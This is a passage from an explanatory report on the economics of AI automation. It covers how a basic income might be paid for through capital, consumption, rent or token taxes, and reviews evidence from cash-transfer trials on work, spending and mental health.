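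Albrecht is right that the endpoint needs stronger assumptions than easy substitution, but income would still be very unequal short of it. Suppose owners get 76 per cent of income, capital income is as concentrated as share ownership in America (a Gini of 0.9), and every worker earns the same wage. The Gini for total income would then be 0.76 times 0.9, or 0.68, which is above the record held by South Africa.

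Trammell has become less sure about labour's share. He told Patel in a June 2026 interview that fully automating many goods could raise or lower it. People might soon have as much as they want of everything machines make, and spend the rest of their money on human performers. Nothing is fully automated yet, and workers along the whole supply chain still receive about half the value of American computers and electronics.

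He himself still predicts that labour's share will fall, because people keep inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian of the distant past might have guessed that people with plenty would tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented many more products, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. But the prediction depends on how fast new machine-made products appear compared with new things that people want from one another, and nobody has measured that.

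### Who pays a tax on capital

The obvious remedy is to tax capital and share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive capital tax. Albrecht replies that workers might end up paying it. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, the tax makes them save less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

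Suppose the gross-substitutes economy has 1,000 machines, savers accept no return below the present 33 per cent, and the state taxes machine earnings at 23 per cent. Machines then have to earn about 43 per cent before tax, which they do only once their number has fallen to 200. Wages drop from 104 to 60, and the tax raises about 20. Even if workers received all of that revenue, they would have only about 80, so the tax would leave them worse off.

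Real savers are probably less rigid, and the stock of machines would take years to shrink. The result also depends on wages rising with the number of machines. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages are 50 whether there are 200 machines or 1,000, so a tax on capital can't lower them. Albrecht's objection therefore applies most strongly to the transition, when people still have jobs to lose, and is much weaker for the society that lives on a basic income.

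Cowen quotes the economist Tom Holden, who argues that taxing capital today lowers only the level of output, but would lower the growth rate if capital were essentially the only input. Trammell and Patel agree, but think slower growth is worth accepting to limit inequality. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxing consumption once AI displaces labour, at least at first. A state might also struggle to collect either tax from owners who can move their capital abroad.

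### Wealth that its owners never spend

Holden also doubts that inequality of wealth is the right concern. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, paraphrases him as saying that inequality of consumption is what matters. A billionaire who reinvests everything and lives in a small flat takes very little from anyone else.

This reply holds for the early years of the saving table. Where the richest 1 per cent save 80 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 40 per cent, the rich begin with 54 per cent of the capital but do only 28 per cent of the consuming. After 50 years, they own 89 per cent of the capital and do 72 per cent of the consuming. High saving by the rich delays inequality of consumption but eventually makes it larger, unless they keep raising their saving rate indefinitely.

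Zvi would accept enormous fortunes if everyone else lived long and well, but he concedes people often have reason to fear inequality because wealth becomes power. Unspent wealth can buy newspapers and election campaigns. He also doubts that anyone's property rights would survive long enough for the argument to hold. That doubt is strongest for scenarios with superintelligence, where people talk of owning galaxies, and weaker for a few decades of human-level AI.

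### Countries with few machines

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little because they lacked equipment and know-how, so importing both raised output quickly. A new clothing factory paid wages to thousands of people, some of whom saved or sent their children to school.

A foreign company could build a fully automated factory in a poor country and hire nobody there. The country would receive some rent and perhaps some tax, but the profits would go to the owners abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could undo the gains poor countries have made from joining the world economy, because it reduces the need for labour and raw materials and favours the leading firms of rich countries. Trammell and Patel expect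 each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it starts with.

This proportion would leave poor countries with very small basic incomes. Suppose one country has $400,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both earn 10 per cent on it. If each shares out 30 per cent of that income, people in the first country get $12,000 a year and people in the second get $300. Even with an honest government and an excellent payment system, the second country could pay a living income only with money from abroad, and Trammell and Patel consider large transfers between countries even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

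Oil and minerals would provide enough income for a few countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the energy there. But natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest half of humanity owned every mine and oil well, the income per person would be only about a tenth of the world average.

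Workers in poor countries might keep their jobs for longer than workers in rich ones. If replacing a worker with AI costs $7 an hour, an American can't live on a competing wage, but someone who earns $2 an hour still costs less than the AI. Poor countries could therefore go on attracting employers for some years after Americans had stopped working. Their wages could rise only to $7 an hour, though, and that limit would fall as chips became cheaper.

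### A payment on top of unequal ownership

If a state takes the same fraction of everyone's income and pays the money out equally as a basic income, the Gini coefficient of income inequality falls by that fraction. To lower it from 0.95 to 0.42, the present American figure before redistribution, the state would have to share out 56 per cent of all income. Sharing out 20 per cent would keep the Gini at or below 0.8, however concentrated ownership became.

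That limit holds only if the payment grows with the economy. Suppose the payment starts at 20 per cent of average income but rises only with prices, while real income per person grows by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years, the payment is worth less than 2 per cent of average income. Recipients can still buy the same groceries, but they have little chance when they bid against owners, for example for land in cities.

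A generous payment could also let poor families become owners of capital. Someone who saves $2,000 of it each year at a return of 5 per cent has about $240,000 after 40 years, which brings in another $12,000 a year. Such saving replaces some of the upward mobility that wages used to allow, but only while the payment leaves money to save after food and rent.

Even temporary cuts to the payment can therefore do lasting harm. If a government halves the payment for a few bad years, poorer households have to sell their shares to pay the rent, and richer households buy them. Restoring the payment doesn't return the shares, so each such episode leaves more people without an income of their own and dependent on the next decision about the payment.

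## Whether taxes could pay for a basic income

How often a government has to cut a basic income depends on what the payment costs and how much the state can tax. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Semafor that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) gives American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, as $29.35 trillion in the third quarter of 2024. The payment would take about 12.6 per cent of that.

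A person living alone would struggle on a basic income at Bourne's rate. Even $15,000 a year is slightly below the poverty line for one person, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Paying everyone that much would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The household of four at the start of this report would manage better, because it would receive $48,000 at Bourne's rate and pay only one rent.

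If the economy grows, a given basic income takes a smaller share of GDP, so the same share could fund a larger payment. The table assumes that population and prices stay the same.

| Size of the economy | Cost of $12,000 each | Cost of $24,000 each | What 12.6% of GDP pays each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12.6% of GDP | 25.2% of GDP | $12,000 |
| Twice as large | 6.3% | 12.6% | $24,000 |
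| Five times | 2.5% | 5.0% | $60,000 |
| Ten times | 1.3% | 2.5% | $120,000 |

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double and 116 to grow tenfold. At 5 per cent, doubling takes 14 years and tenfold growth takes 47. A basic income is therefore easy to afford if the growth comes before wages collapse, but hard if it comes afterwards. In Korinek and Suh's fastest simulation, wages collapse after about three years, possibly before the economy has doubled.

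These are gross costs, which count every payment and ignore the tax that recipients pay towards it. Suppose three people earn nothing, $50,000 and $150,000, and a flat tax of 18 per cent funds a payment of $12,000 to each of them. The first gains $12,000. The second pays $9,000 in tax and gains $3,000 overall, and the third pays $27,000 and loses $15,000. The gross cost is $36,000, but the net cost, which is the amount that moves from one person to another, is only $15,000.

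The gross cost of a basic income sets the tax rate, and everyone in the example loses 18 cents of each extra dollar they earn. The net cost, which supporters often call the true cost, shows the amount that richer people give up. The difference between the two shrinks as jobs disappear. If 90 people in 100 have no other income, at least 90 per cent of the gross cost is a real transfer from the other ten.

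A state could also save money by abolishing the benefits that a basic income replaces. But pensioners and disabled people often receive more than a flat payment would give them. Dynan and colleagues note that a basic income of $15,000 would be less than two-thirds of the average American retirement benefit.

### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how capable AI must become before its profits could pay for a basic income without new taxes or new jobs. He assumes a payment of $12,000 a year to adults only, which would cost about 11 per cent of GDP.

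| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public share of capital income, through taxes or ownership | 0.145 |
| c | Part of that income lost to running costs | 0.6 |
| a | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 |
| k | Capital stock divided by yearly GDP | 3.28 |
| A | General productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.08 |
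| γ | Productivity of AI relative to earlier automation | To be found |

The ratio of capital to GDP, k, depends on saving. Americans invest 22 per cent of GDP a year, capital loses 5.6 per cent of its value a year, and productivity grows by 1.1 per cent a year. The ratio settles where investment is just enough to replace the lost capital and keep the stock growing as fast as productivity, so k is 0.22/(0.056 + 0.011), or about 3.28 years of GDP.

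Let R be capital's share of GDP. The state collects the fraction Θ of it and loses the fraction c of what it collects, so the budget balances if Θ(1 − c)R is at least b. In Nayebi's model, capital's share is

R = (γa)^(1/σ) ÷ (Ak)^((1 − σ)/σ).

With the values in the table, this comes to about 0.14 × γ^1.52. The threshold is the value of γ at which R is just large enough, which is

γ = (b ÷ [0.14 × Θ(1 − c)])^0.66.

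Nayebi's main estimate is that AI must be five to six times as productive as earlier automation, and the formula does give 5.6. But a state that keeps 5.8 per cent of capital income (0.145 × 0.4) could pay out 11 per cent of GDP only if capital income were 190 per cent of GDP (0.11 ÷ 0.058). That is impossible however productive AI becomes, because capital can't receive more than the whole of GDP.

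The state could pay for a basic income if it collected a larger share of capital income. If it collects a third and running costs take half of that revenue, capital has to receive 66 per cent of GDP and γ has to be about 2.8. With those running costs, collecting less than 22 per cent would not be enough, however large capital's share of GDP became.

Some of the other assumptions make the threshold too high. The figure for c comes partly from an estimate of OpenAI's profit margins, but capital's share of GDP is already what remains after firms have paid for labour and materials, so the formula may subtract some costs twice. With γ at 1, the formula gives capital only 14 per cent of GDP. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) puts capital's share today at about 34 per cent. Using that share would lower the threshold from 2.8 to about 1.5.

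The assumption about public revenue is too generous. Nayebi bases the figure of 14.5 per cent on the effective rate of federal corporate tax, but that tax already pays for other programmes. If the state spent all of it on a basic income, it would have to cut those programmes or fund them another way.

γ is also hard to interpret. If AI only made machines more productive at their existing tasks, capital's share would fall, because the tasks in this model are complements. Nayebi avoids this by having γ raise the weight of automated tasks in the whole economy. A γ of 5 therefore doesn't mean that machines work five times as fast, and nobody has measured γ. His projected dates, from 2028 to 2052, assume that γ doubles every one to ten years.

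He also finds that monopoly lowers the threshold, since firms without rivals make larger profits for the state to collect. But they make those profits by charging more, so the same payment buys less. The formula probably exaggerates the effect, since with three equal firms it puts pure profit at a third of GDP.

In a society that has automated nearly all work, capital receives almost all of GDP. To pay for a basic income worth 12.6 per cent of GDP, the state must therefore collect about that share of capital income, on top of what it collects for other spending. Better AI makes GDP larger but doesn't change that percentage.

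### What is left to tax

Rich countries now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the maximum revenue from such a tax. People work less as the tax rises, so revenue peaks at a rate below 100 per cent. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours in response to the tax, peak revenue is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of GDP.

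With ε at 0.5, the peak is 49 per cent of GDP when capital receives 35 per cent of income. It falls to 9.5 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent, and to 1 per cent when capital receives 99 per cent. In that last case, even a nearly total tax on wages would pay for less than a tenth of Bourne's basic income.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of this revenue with a tax on consumption, such as a value-added tax. They prefer it to a tax on capital income because the latter discourages people from investing for the long term. Suppose an owner invests $1 million at 10 per cent a year and eventually spends it all. A 25 per cent consumption tax takes a fifth of the money, whether the owner spends it tomorrow or in 50 years. A 20 per cent tax on each year's return leaves the owner with 17 per cent less after ten years than if the returns were untaxed, and 60 per cent less after 50.

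A steady consumption tax works like a one-time levy on the wealth people already have, plus a tax on any wages they still earn. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, the state could raise this tax without limit and divide the revenue equally. Everyone would then consume almost the same amount, and owners would still have the right incentive to invest.

Real consumption taxes run into problems much sooner. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of 37.5 per cent would replace all present American taxes, which raise about a quarter of GDP. Adding Bourne's basic income would lift the rate to about 56 per cent. Recipients would pay the tax too, so their $12,000 would buy only about $7,700 of goods at pre-tax prices. Raising the payment enough to buy the full $12,000 worth would require a rate of about 70 per cent.

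This assumes that consumption stays at two-thirds of GDP. If owners receive nearly all income and save most of it, consumption might fall to 40 per cent, and the required rate would rise to about 137 per cent. An item priced at $100 before tax would then cost $237, which would give people a strong reason to smuggle it or make it at home. The state could instead borrow against the tax that owners will pay when they spend their savings, but some of them may never do so.

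If evasion limits the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital income as second best. They also consider a later stage in which AI systems absorb resources for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of their model, the best tax at that stage takes about 4 per cent of the AI systems' capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. If the capital earned 10 per cent, it would still grow by 6 per cent a year.

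Corporate rents are a better target for taxation than ordinary returns. A *rent* is a return above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, such as the extra profit of a firm with no rivals. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, a firm that invests $100 deducts the whole amount at once and saves $50 of tax. If the investment returns $105 a year later, the state takes $52.50 and the firm keeps $52.50. The firm put in only $50 of its own money, so it still earns 5 per cent. If the investment returns $130, the firm earns 30 per cent on its $50, and the state collects $65, which is $15 more than the $50 it gave up.

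This tax should not discourage investment, but it only works if the state also shares the losses. The state has to refund half the cost of failed investments, even to firms with no other profits to deduct the losses from. High returns can also be a reward for risk. An investor who backs ten start-ups may need one enormous success to cover nine failures, and if the state treats all of that success as rent, it will discourage such investments.

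Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it or make less of it. But income from natural resources is such a small share of total income that taxing all of it would raise well under half the cost of Bourne's payment. That share might grow if land becomes the main thing that machines can't make more of, though Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that this could take a long time.

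Several proposals tax AI directly. Alex Bores, a New York politician, told Semafor that he wants to fund payments partly through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to work at first, because ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. They expect it to raise less later, because firms can copy software onto every available chip at almost no cost, so software becomes plentiful while chips and robots become scarce. In their model, income from software shrinks towards zero as a share of GDP, so a percentage tax on it raises almost nothing. A fixed charge per token might keep raising money for longer, but AI companies could change what counts as a token.

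Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax only when people buy AI services for their own use, making it a consumption tax. If a bakery also had to pay it on its AI accountant, the tax would raise the price of bread and push the bakery towards less efficient bookkeeping. They would leave taxes on compute and robots for the later stage, because imposing them earlier would discourage people from building the machines that make the economy richer.

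Growiec and colleagues conclude instead that taxing capital, including compute and robots, and giving everyone a share of the capital would do more to reduce inequality. They compare the distribution of income and deliberately leave saving decisions out of their model, so they don't count the investment that a capital tax discourages. Korinek and Lockwood do count that loss, but their strongest result depends on a consumption tax that owners can't avoid. Which tax is better therefore depends on whether it is harder to keep owners investing under a capital tax or to collect a consumption tax from them.

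### What the simulations find

Benzell and Ye compare several ways of paying for a basic income in a model of 17 regions covering nearly the whole world economy. In their main scenario, automation is ten times as fast as now. American GDP in 2050 is roughly 70 to 75 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, and capital's share of income rises to 60 per cent by 2060. They then add a yearly payment of $5,000 on top of existing benefits.

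If the state funds the basic income through a progressive income tax, a value-added tax or an increase in all personal taxes, the lowest-earning 76 per cent of Americans end up considerably better off, while people with high or middling skills lose. GDP in 2050 is only 2 to 3 per cent lower. If one country alone raises its corporate tax to fund the payment, firms leave and every group ends up worse off, including the recipients.

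These results are encouraging about a modest payment in an economy where work still provides 40 per cent of income. They are weaker evidence about a society without jobs, where an income tax would have to fall almost entirely on the same mobile capital as the corporate tax. Benzell and Ye had not yet simulated a capital share of 90 per cent or more, because it conflicted with governments' planned budgets. In the short term, some countries that adopt little automation, such as Mexico, would lose so much investment that they couldn't pay for their existing welfare programmes, but in the long term, global growth would be so fast that governments would have more revenue than they had planned to spend.

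Dynan and colleagues study how milder changes to the American economy would affect federal debt if Congress left present policies alone. None of their scenarios includes a basic income. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, projects that debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later.

| Effect of AI | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
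|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | None | – | 175% of GDP |
| All incomes rise together | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126% |
| Inequality rises and 2% of workers lose their place | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | About 126% |
| 6% of workers lose their place | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the one with rising inequality but does not reduce debt any more. All the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues estimate is taxed at an effective federal rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for all income of the richest fifth. If some of the gain had gone to wages in that fifth, debt would have fallen to 81 per cent of GDP.

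If full automation sent all income to capital, the same 15 per cent would be a rough estimate of federal revenue as a share of GDP under present tax law. Bourne's basic income would cost 12.6 per cent of GDP, leaving very little for hospitals, defence and interest on the debt. The main problem is that current law taxes capital income most lightly, rather than that the economy would lack money for a basic income.

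Even the improvement in the table depends on an assumption about benefits. In the scenario where all incomes rise together, debt falls by 39 points, and 30 of those come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise only with prices. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending lag behind GDP for long, because in the past they have kept most kinds of spending fairly steady as a share of GDP.

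### Owners who can leave

A country that taxes capital heavily risks losing machines to countries that tax it less. Suppose a data centre earns 12 per cent a year before tax wherever it is built. If its owner pays a 10 per cent tax on those earnings abroad, the owner keeps 10.8 per cent. With a 40 per cent tax at home, the data centre would have to earn 18 per cent there for the owner to keep as much, and few locations are that much more profitable.

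Automation might make it easier to move to avoid higher taxes, because a factory that employs nobody doesn't need to be near skilled workers. But it still needs land, a power supply and permission to build, so some owners would stay and pay more. A company can also leave its machines where they are and move only its profits, for example by having a subsidiary in a tax haven own the software and charge the rest of the company to use it.

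A consumption tax avoids much of this problem because it depends on where the buyer lives. A firm that moves its factory abroad still faces the tax when it sells to customers at home. Countries could similarly base corporate tax on the share of each company's sales made within their borders. That gives large, rich countries more power than small ones, since few companies would give up the American market. But owners can still avoid a consumption tax by emigrating and spending their money elsewhere.

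The evidence on emigration is mixed, so a state shouldn't assume everyone would leave. Dynan and colleagues report an estimate that a permanent wealth tax on Californian billionaires could raise substantial revenue even after some of them moved away. Leaving California is easier than leaving the United States, which taxes its citizens wherever they live. But a tax that had to support most of the population would probably be much higher than any state has proposed.

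If all countries taxed capital at the same rate, its owners would save no tax by moving it. Benzell and Ye accept that coordination would make a corporate tax a better way to fund a basic income, and they point to the agreement by more than 140 countries on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on corporate profits. But a fully automated country that kept its other spending at today's level and added Bourne's payment would have to collect about 38 per cent of GDP. If it taxed capital above the 15 per cent minimum to raise this, other countries could attract that capital with lower rates. Countries could agree on a higher minimum, but each one that joined would make it more profitable for another to stay out.

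### Whether anyone would buy the output

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) models AI driving wages to zero, then assumes that demand would collapse as well. Its equations describe only production and include no buyers, so they don't show that an economy without wages would collapse because nobody could buy what the machines make, as the paper concludes and many people believe.

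Whatever a firm receives for its output becomes somebody's income. Suppose an economy produces 100 and wages fall from 60 to zero, so owners receive the whole 100. If they spend 30 on themselves and 70 on new robots, data centres and power stations, firms still sell everything they make. The economy would keep running, but it would produce fewer cheap clothes and more robots.

Demand could still fall short if owners wanted to save more than anyone wanted to invest. If they save 70 but find only 50 worth of profitable investments, goods worth 20 go unsold and firms cut production. Lower interest rates normally close such a gap by encouraging investment and discouraging saving, but a central bank can't push rates far below zero. Dynan and colleagues see a risk of a lasting shortfall when income moves to rich people, who save a larger share of it.

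During the years of rapid building, the opposite seems more likely. In Benzell and Ye's simulations, firms want so much new capital that interest rates rise sharply. In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) says that investment in AI pushes interest rates up, while workers who fear for their jobs push them down by saving more. If job losses caused a shortfall in demand, he would rely more on government spending and taxes than on interest rates. A basic income would help in that case, because people with little money spend most of what they get.

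The demand argument doesn't show that owners as a group would support a basic income to keep their customers, though people use it to reassure themselves that they would. If the state taxes owners $100 and recipients spend it on their products, the owners get their $100 back but have given away $100 worth of goods. They would have been richer without the tax, unless those goods would otherwise have gone unsold.

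### Whether AI would keep prices down

Elon Musk has proposed a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. He argues that AI and robots will make output grow far more than the money supply, so the payments won't cause inflation. Pavithran's *‘Best way’ to handle mass AI layoffs?* reports a response from the economist Sanjeev Sanyal, who thinks the plan would bankrupt any government that tried it and that Musk is wrong to treat demand as fixed.

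The effect on prices depends on where the money comes from. If the state taxes owners and gives the money to everyone else, total spending may change little. If it creates new money for Bourne's payment and people spend all of it, spending rises by about 12.6 per cent in the first year, and output has to rise by as much to keep prices level. The 18 per cent growth rates in Korinek and Suh's model would be enough, but AI adds only about two percentage points of growth a year in Benzell and Ye's simulation, which is far too little.

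Sanyal is right that people will find new things to want, but a tax-funded payment wouldn't bankrupt a government that managed to collect the tax. Musk's argument is strongest for goods that robots can make in any quantity. Even then, particular prices can change a lot while the average stays stable. Korinek expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper while things the human economy still needs, such as human contact, become the bottleneck. If the price of machine-made goods halves and rents double, a household that used to spend 40 per cent of its income on rent and the rest on machine-made goods needs 10 per cent more money to live as before.

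### Whether landlords would get the money

A basic income could also push up rents, but landlords could capture all of it only if tenants were willing to spend all of it on housing. Suppose a town has 1,000 identical flats and 1,000 identical households, and nobody can build more. If each household receives an extra $1,000 a month and is willing to spend 30 per cent of it on housing, they bid up the rent on the same flats by $300 a month.

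A $300 rent increase is still serious, because it leaves tenants with only $700 of their $1,000. In a real town, the increase could be smaller if robots made it cheap to build upwards or on empty land nearby. People without jobs could also leave expensive cities, because they would no longer need to live near an employer. But they would still want pleasant weather and to be near friends and good hospitals, and they would have to compete for land and electricity with data centres that might be able to pay much more.

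The state could recover part of the increase in rents by taxing land. If it took four-fifths of the extra $300, it could pay out that $240 again, although some of it would also go into rents. Growiec and colleagues leave land out of their formal model, so their ranking of taxes doesn't account for this effect. By this arithmetic, rents would probably absorb part of a basic income, but they would absorb most of it only in places where many people want to live and nobody can build more housing.

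### Payments that follow prices or GDP

The law also has to specify how the payment changes over time. A payment that rises only with prices keeps its buying power but shrinks as a share of income, while one that rises with GDP keeps its share. The table starts from $12,000 and 12.6 per cent of GDP. It gives amounts in today's prices and assumes a constant population.

| Years | Growth of the economy | Cost if the payment follows prices | Payment if it follows GDP |
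|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% a year | 10.3% of GDP | $14,600 |
| 10 | 5% a year | 7.7% | $19,500 |
| 30 | 2% a year | 7.0% | $21,700 |
| 30 | 5% a year | 2.9% | $51,900 |
| 50 | 2% a year | 4.7% | $32,300 |
| 50 | 5% a year | 1.1% | $137,600 |

A payment that rises only with prices becomes steadily easier to afford. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income. The savings might be temporary, though, if voters eventually demand a large increase to catch up.

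The choice of price index can also hurt recipients. In the earlier example, machine-made goods halve in price and rents double. If the average household spends 20 per cent of its income on rent, the official index falls by 20 per cent, and a payment tied to it falls by the same proportion. But the cost of living rises by 10 per cent for a household that spends 40 per cent on rent. To protect recipients, the index would have to reflect what they buy.

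If the payment is linked to GDP, a 5 per cent fall in GDP cuts a $12,000 payment by $600 per person, just when people's other income is probably falling. If the payment is linked to prices instead, it doesn't fall, but tax revenue still does, so the state has to borrow. A state could combine the two rules by paying a fixed share of average GDP over the past five years and never letting the payment buy less than it did the year before. It would still need to borrow in bad years, but it could plan to repay the debt when growth returned.

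GDP may also be the wrong measure to link the payment to if much of it consists of machines building more machines. If investment grows much faster than consumption, a payment linked to GDP takes a rising share of the goods people consume, and a state that relies on a consumption tax has to keep raising the rate. Linking the payment to whatever the state taxes would avoid this. Growiec and colleagues, who prefer a tax on capital, would link it to capital income. A state that taxed consumption could link it to total consumption. Revenue and payments would then grow together without a change in the tax rate.

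## What happens when people receive money without working

If recipients of a basic income work less, the state loses the tax on the wages they give up, so the payment costs more than its face value. People debating AI draw opposite conclusions from the same American evidence on whether recipients work less. Ryan Bourne told Semafor that recipients in American trials worked less, enjoyed more leisure and showed little sign of lasting gains in mental health. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a post for the Basic Income Earth Network, argues that working hours fell too little to support the claim that payments make people unwilling to work. Both describe the results accurately but disagree about how large a fall would be worrying.

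### Whether people leave their jobs

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so they can attribute any difference too large to be chance to the extra money. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The average household had three people and an income of about $29,900 a year, which the larger payment raised by about 40 per cent. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more than $24 million to the project, according to The 19th (2024), but OpenResearch, the lab that ran it, operates independently of them.

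*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that employment was 3.9 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients' households received an extra $11,400 a year, but their other income fell by about $3,300, or about 29 cents for each extra dollar, so their total income rose by about $8,100.

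Most of the drop came from people who had no job, rather than people working shorter weeks. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Many low-paid jobs come with fixed hours, so people who want a little more free time may have to take it between jobs.

A fall of 1.4 hours a week is about 5 per cent of the control group's working time. If hours fell linearly as the payment rose, it would take about twenty times the payment, or $19,000 a month, for people to stop working altogether. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the calculation suggests that $1,000 a month wouldn't lead most people to quit their jobs. If most people in this scenario had no job, the main reason would be that wages had collapsed.

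A German trial's results on work are compatible with those of the American trial. Starting in 2021, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who received no payment, and found no difference in employment. But with so few recipients, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the result does not rule out a fall of 3.9 points, as in the American trial. German recipients also reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, almost the same reduction as the Americans.

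The German state lost about €90 a month in taxes and social insurance contributions per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, though this estimate's margin of error also includes zero. At the same rate, Bourne's $3.7 trillion basic income would cost the United States about $280 billion a year in lost revenue. The true figure would probably be lower, because children and most pensioners have no jobs to leave. The loss also shrinks as AI takes over paid work, because people have fewer taxable wages to give up. Discouraging work is therefore a much stronger objection to a basic income now than in the society this scenario describes.

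In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people and let them keep the money if they found a job. The sum was close to the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so the main change was the removal of conditions. Some supporters had hoped this would draw people into work. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Verho and colleagues that found no effect on employment. The result is weak evidence about whether people would leave their jobs, because the recipients started out unemployed.

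Smaller American pilots have had more encouraging results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reviews 122 pilots that paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials that had published results on employment, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to work. But the 122 pilots paid an average of less than about $12,000 per recipient in total, compared with $36,000 in Texas and Illinois, and an average across many small trials can hide a lot of random variation in their results.

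Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) claims that cash strengthens employment. The advocacy group's evidence combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The weaker evidence is a problem for programmes that ran during the recovery from the pandemic, when employment was rising anyway. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* reports that work increased in both groups of the OpenResearch trial as jobs came back, but increased less among people who received $1,000. A researcher who had followed only the recipients would have seen employment rise and might have credited the cash.

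### Where the time and money go

The American recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues asked them to record whole days on a phone app, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients also did not use the money to hold out for better jobs. The researchers asked about dozens of features of each job and found no improvement, and could rule out a pay rise of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the researchers detected no increase in the number who did.

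Education is the main possible exception. According to CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, a commentary from an American think tank, participants in their twenties worked a little under two hours a week less and spent most of that time on education instead. Vivalt and colleagues are more cautious, because the increase in years of education completed by people in their twenties was not statistically significant, and older participants if anything completed less. The German trial found that enrolment in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points. Payments probably help some young people to study, but the participants in these trials were preparing for a labour market that still rewarded qualifications.

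The 19th reported that recipients in Texas and Illinois spent more on ordinary things, including $67 a month more on food than the control group. They saved almost nothing. In Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate, recipients ended the three years about $1,000 further in debt than the control group, although the estimate is uncertain enough that a gain of $5,000 is possible.

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that German recipients did save, putting aside €447 a month more than the control group, over a third of the payment, and giving another 7 to 8 per cent to charity, friends and family. But the German recipients had nobody else in the household to support, and 94 per cent of them had paid work when the trial began, compared with 58 per cent of the Americans.

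This difference matters for whether families without wealth could gradually buy shares in an automated economy by saving part of their basic income. The German results show that people will save part of a payment when their wages already cover the rent. In a society without wages, the payment would have to cover the rent, so recipients would probably behave more like the American participants unless the payment was much larger than in either trial.

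### Why Germans felt better and Americans didn't

The trials' results differ far more on mental health than on work. In the United States, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. The trial had enough participants to rule out small benefits on many measures.

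In Germany, an index of recipients' mental health and wellbeing rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the group to above about 65 per cent of it. The benefit was still 0.36 standard deviations 18 months after the last payment. The gain in recipients' satisfaction with their income shrank from 0.68 standard deviations after six months to 0.35 at the end of the three years as they got used to having the money, but the benefits of better sleep and extra time with friends did not fade in this way.

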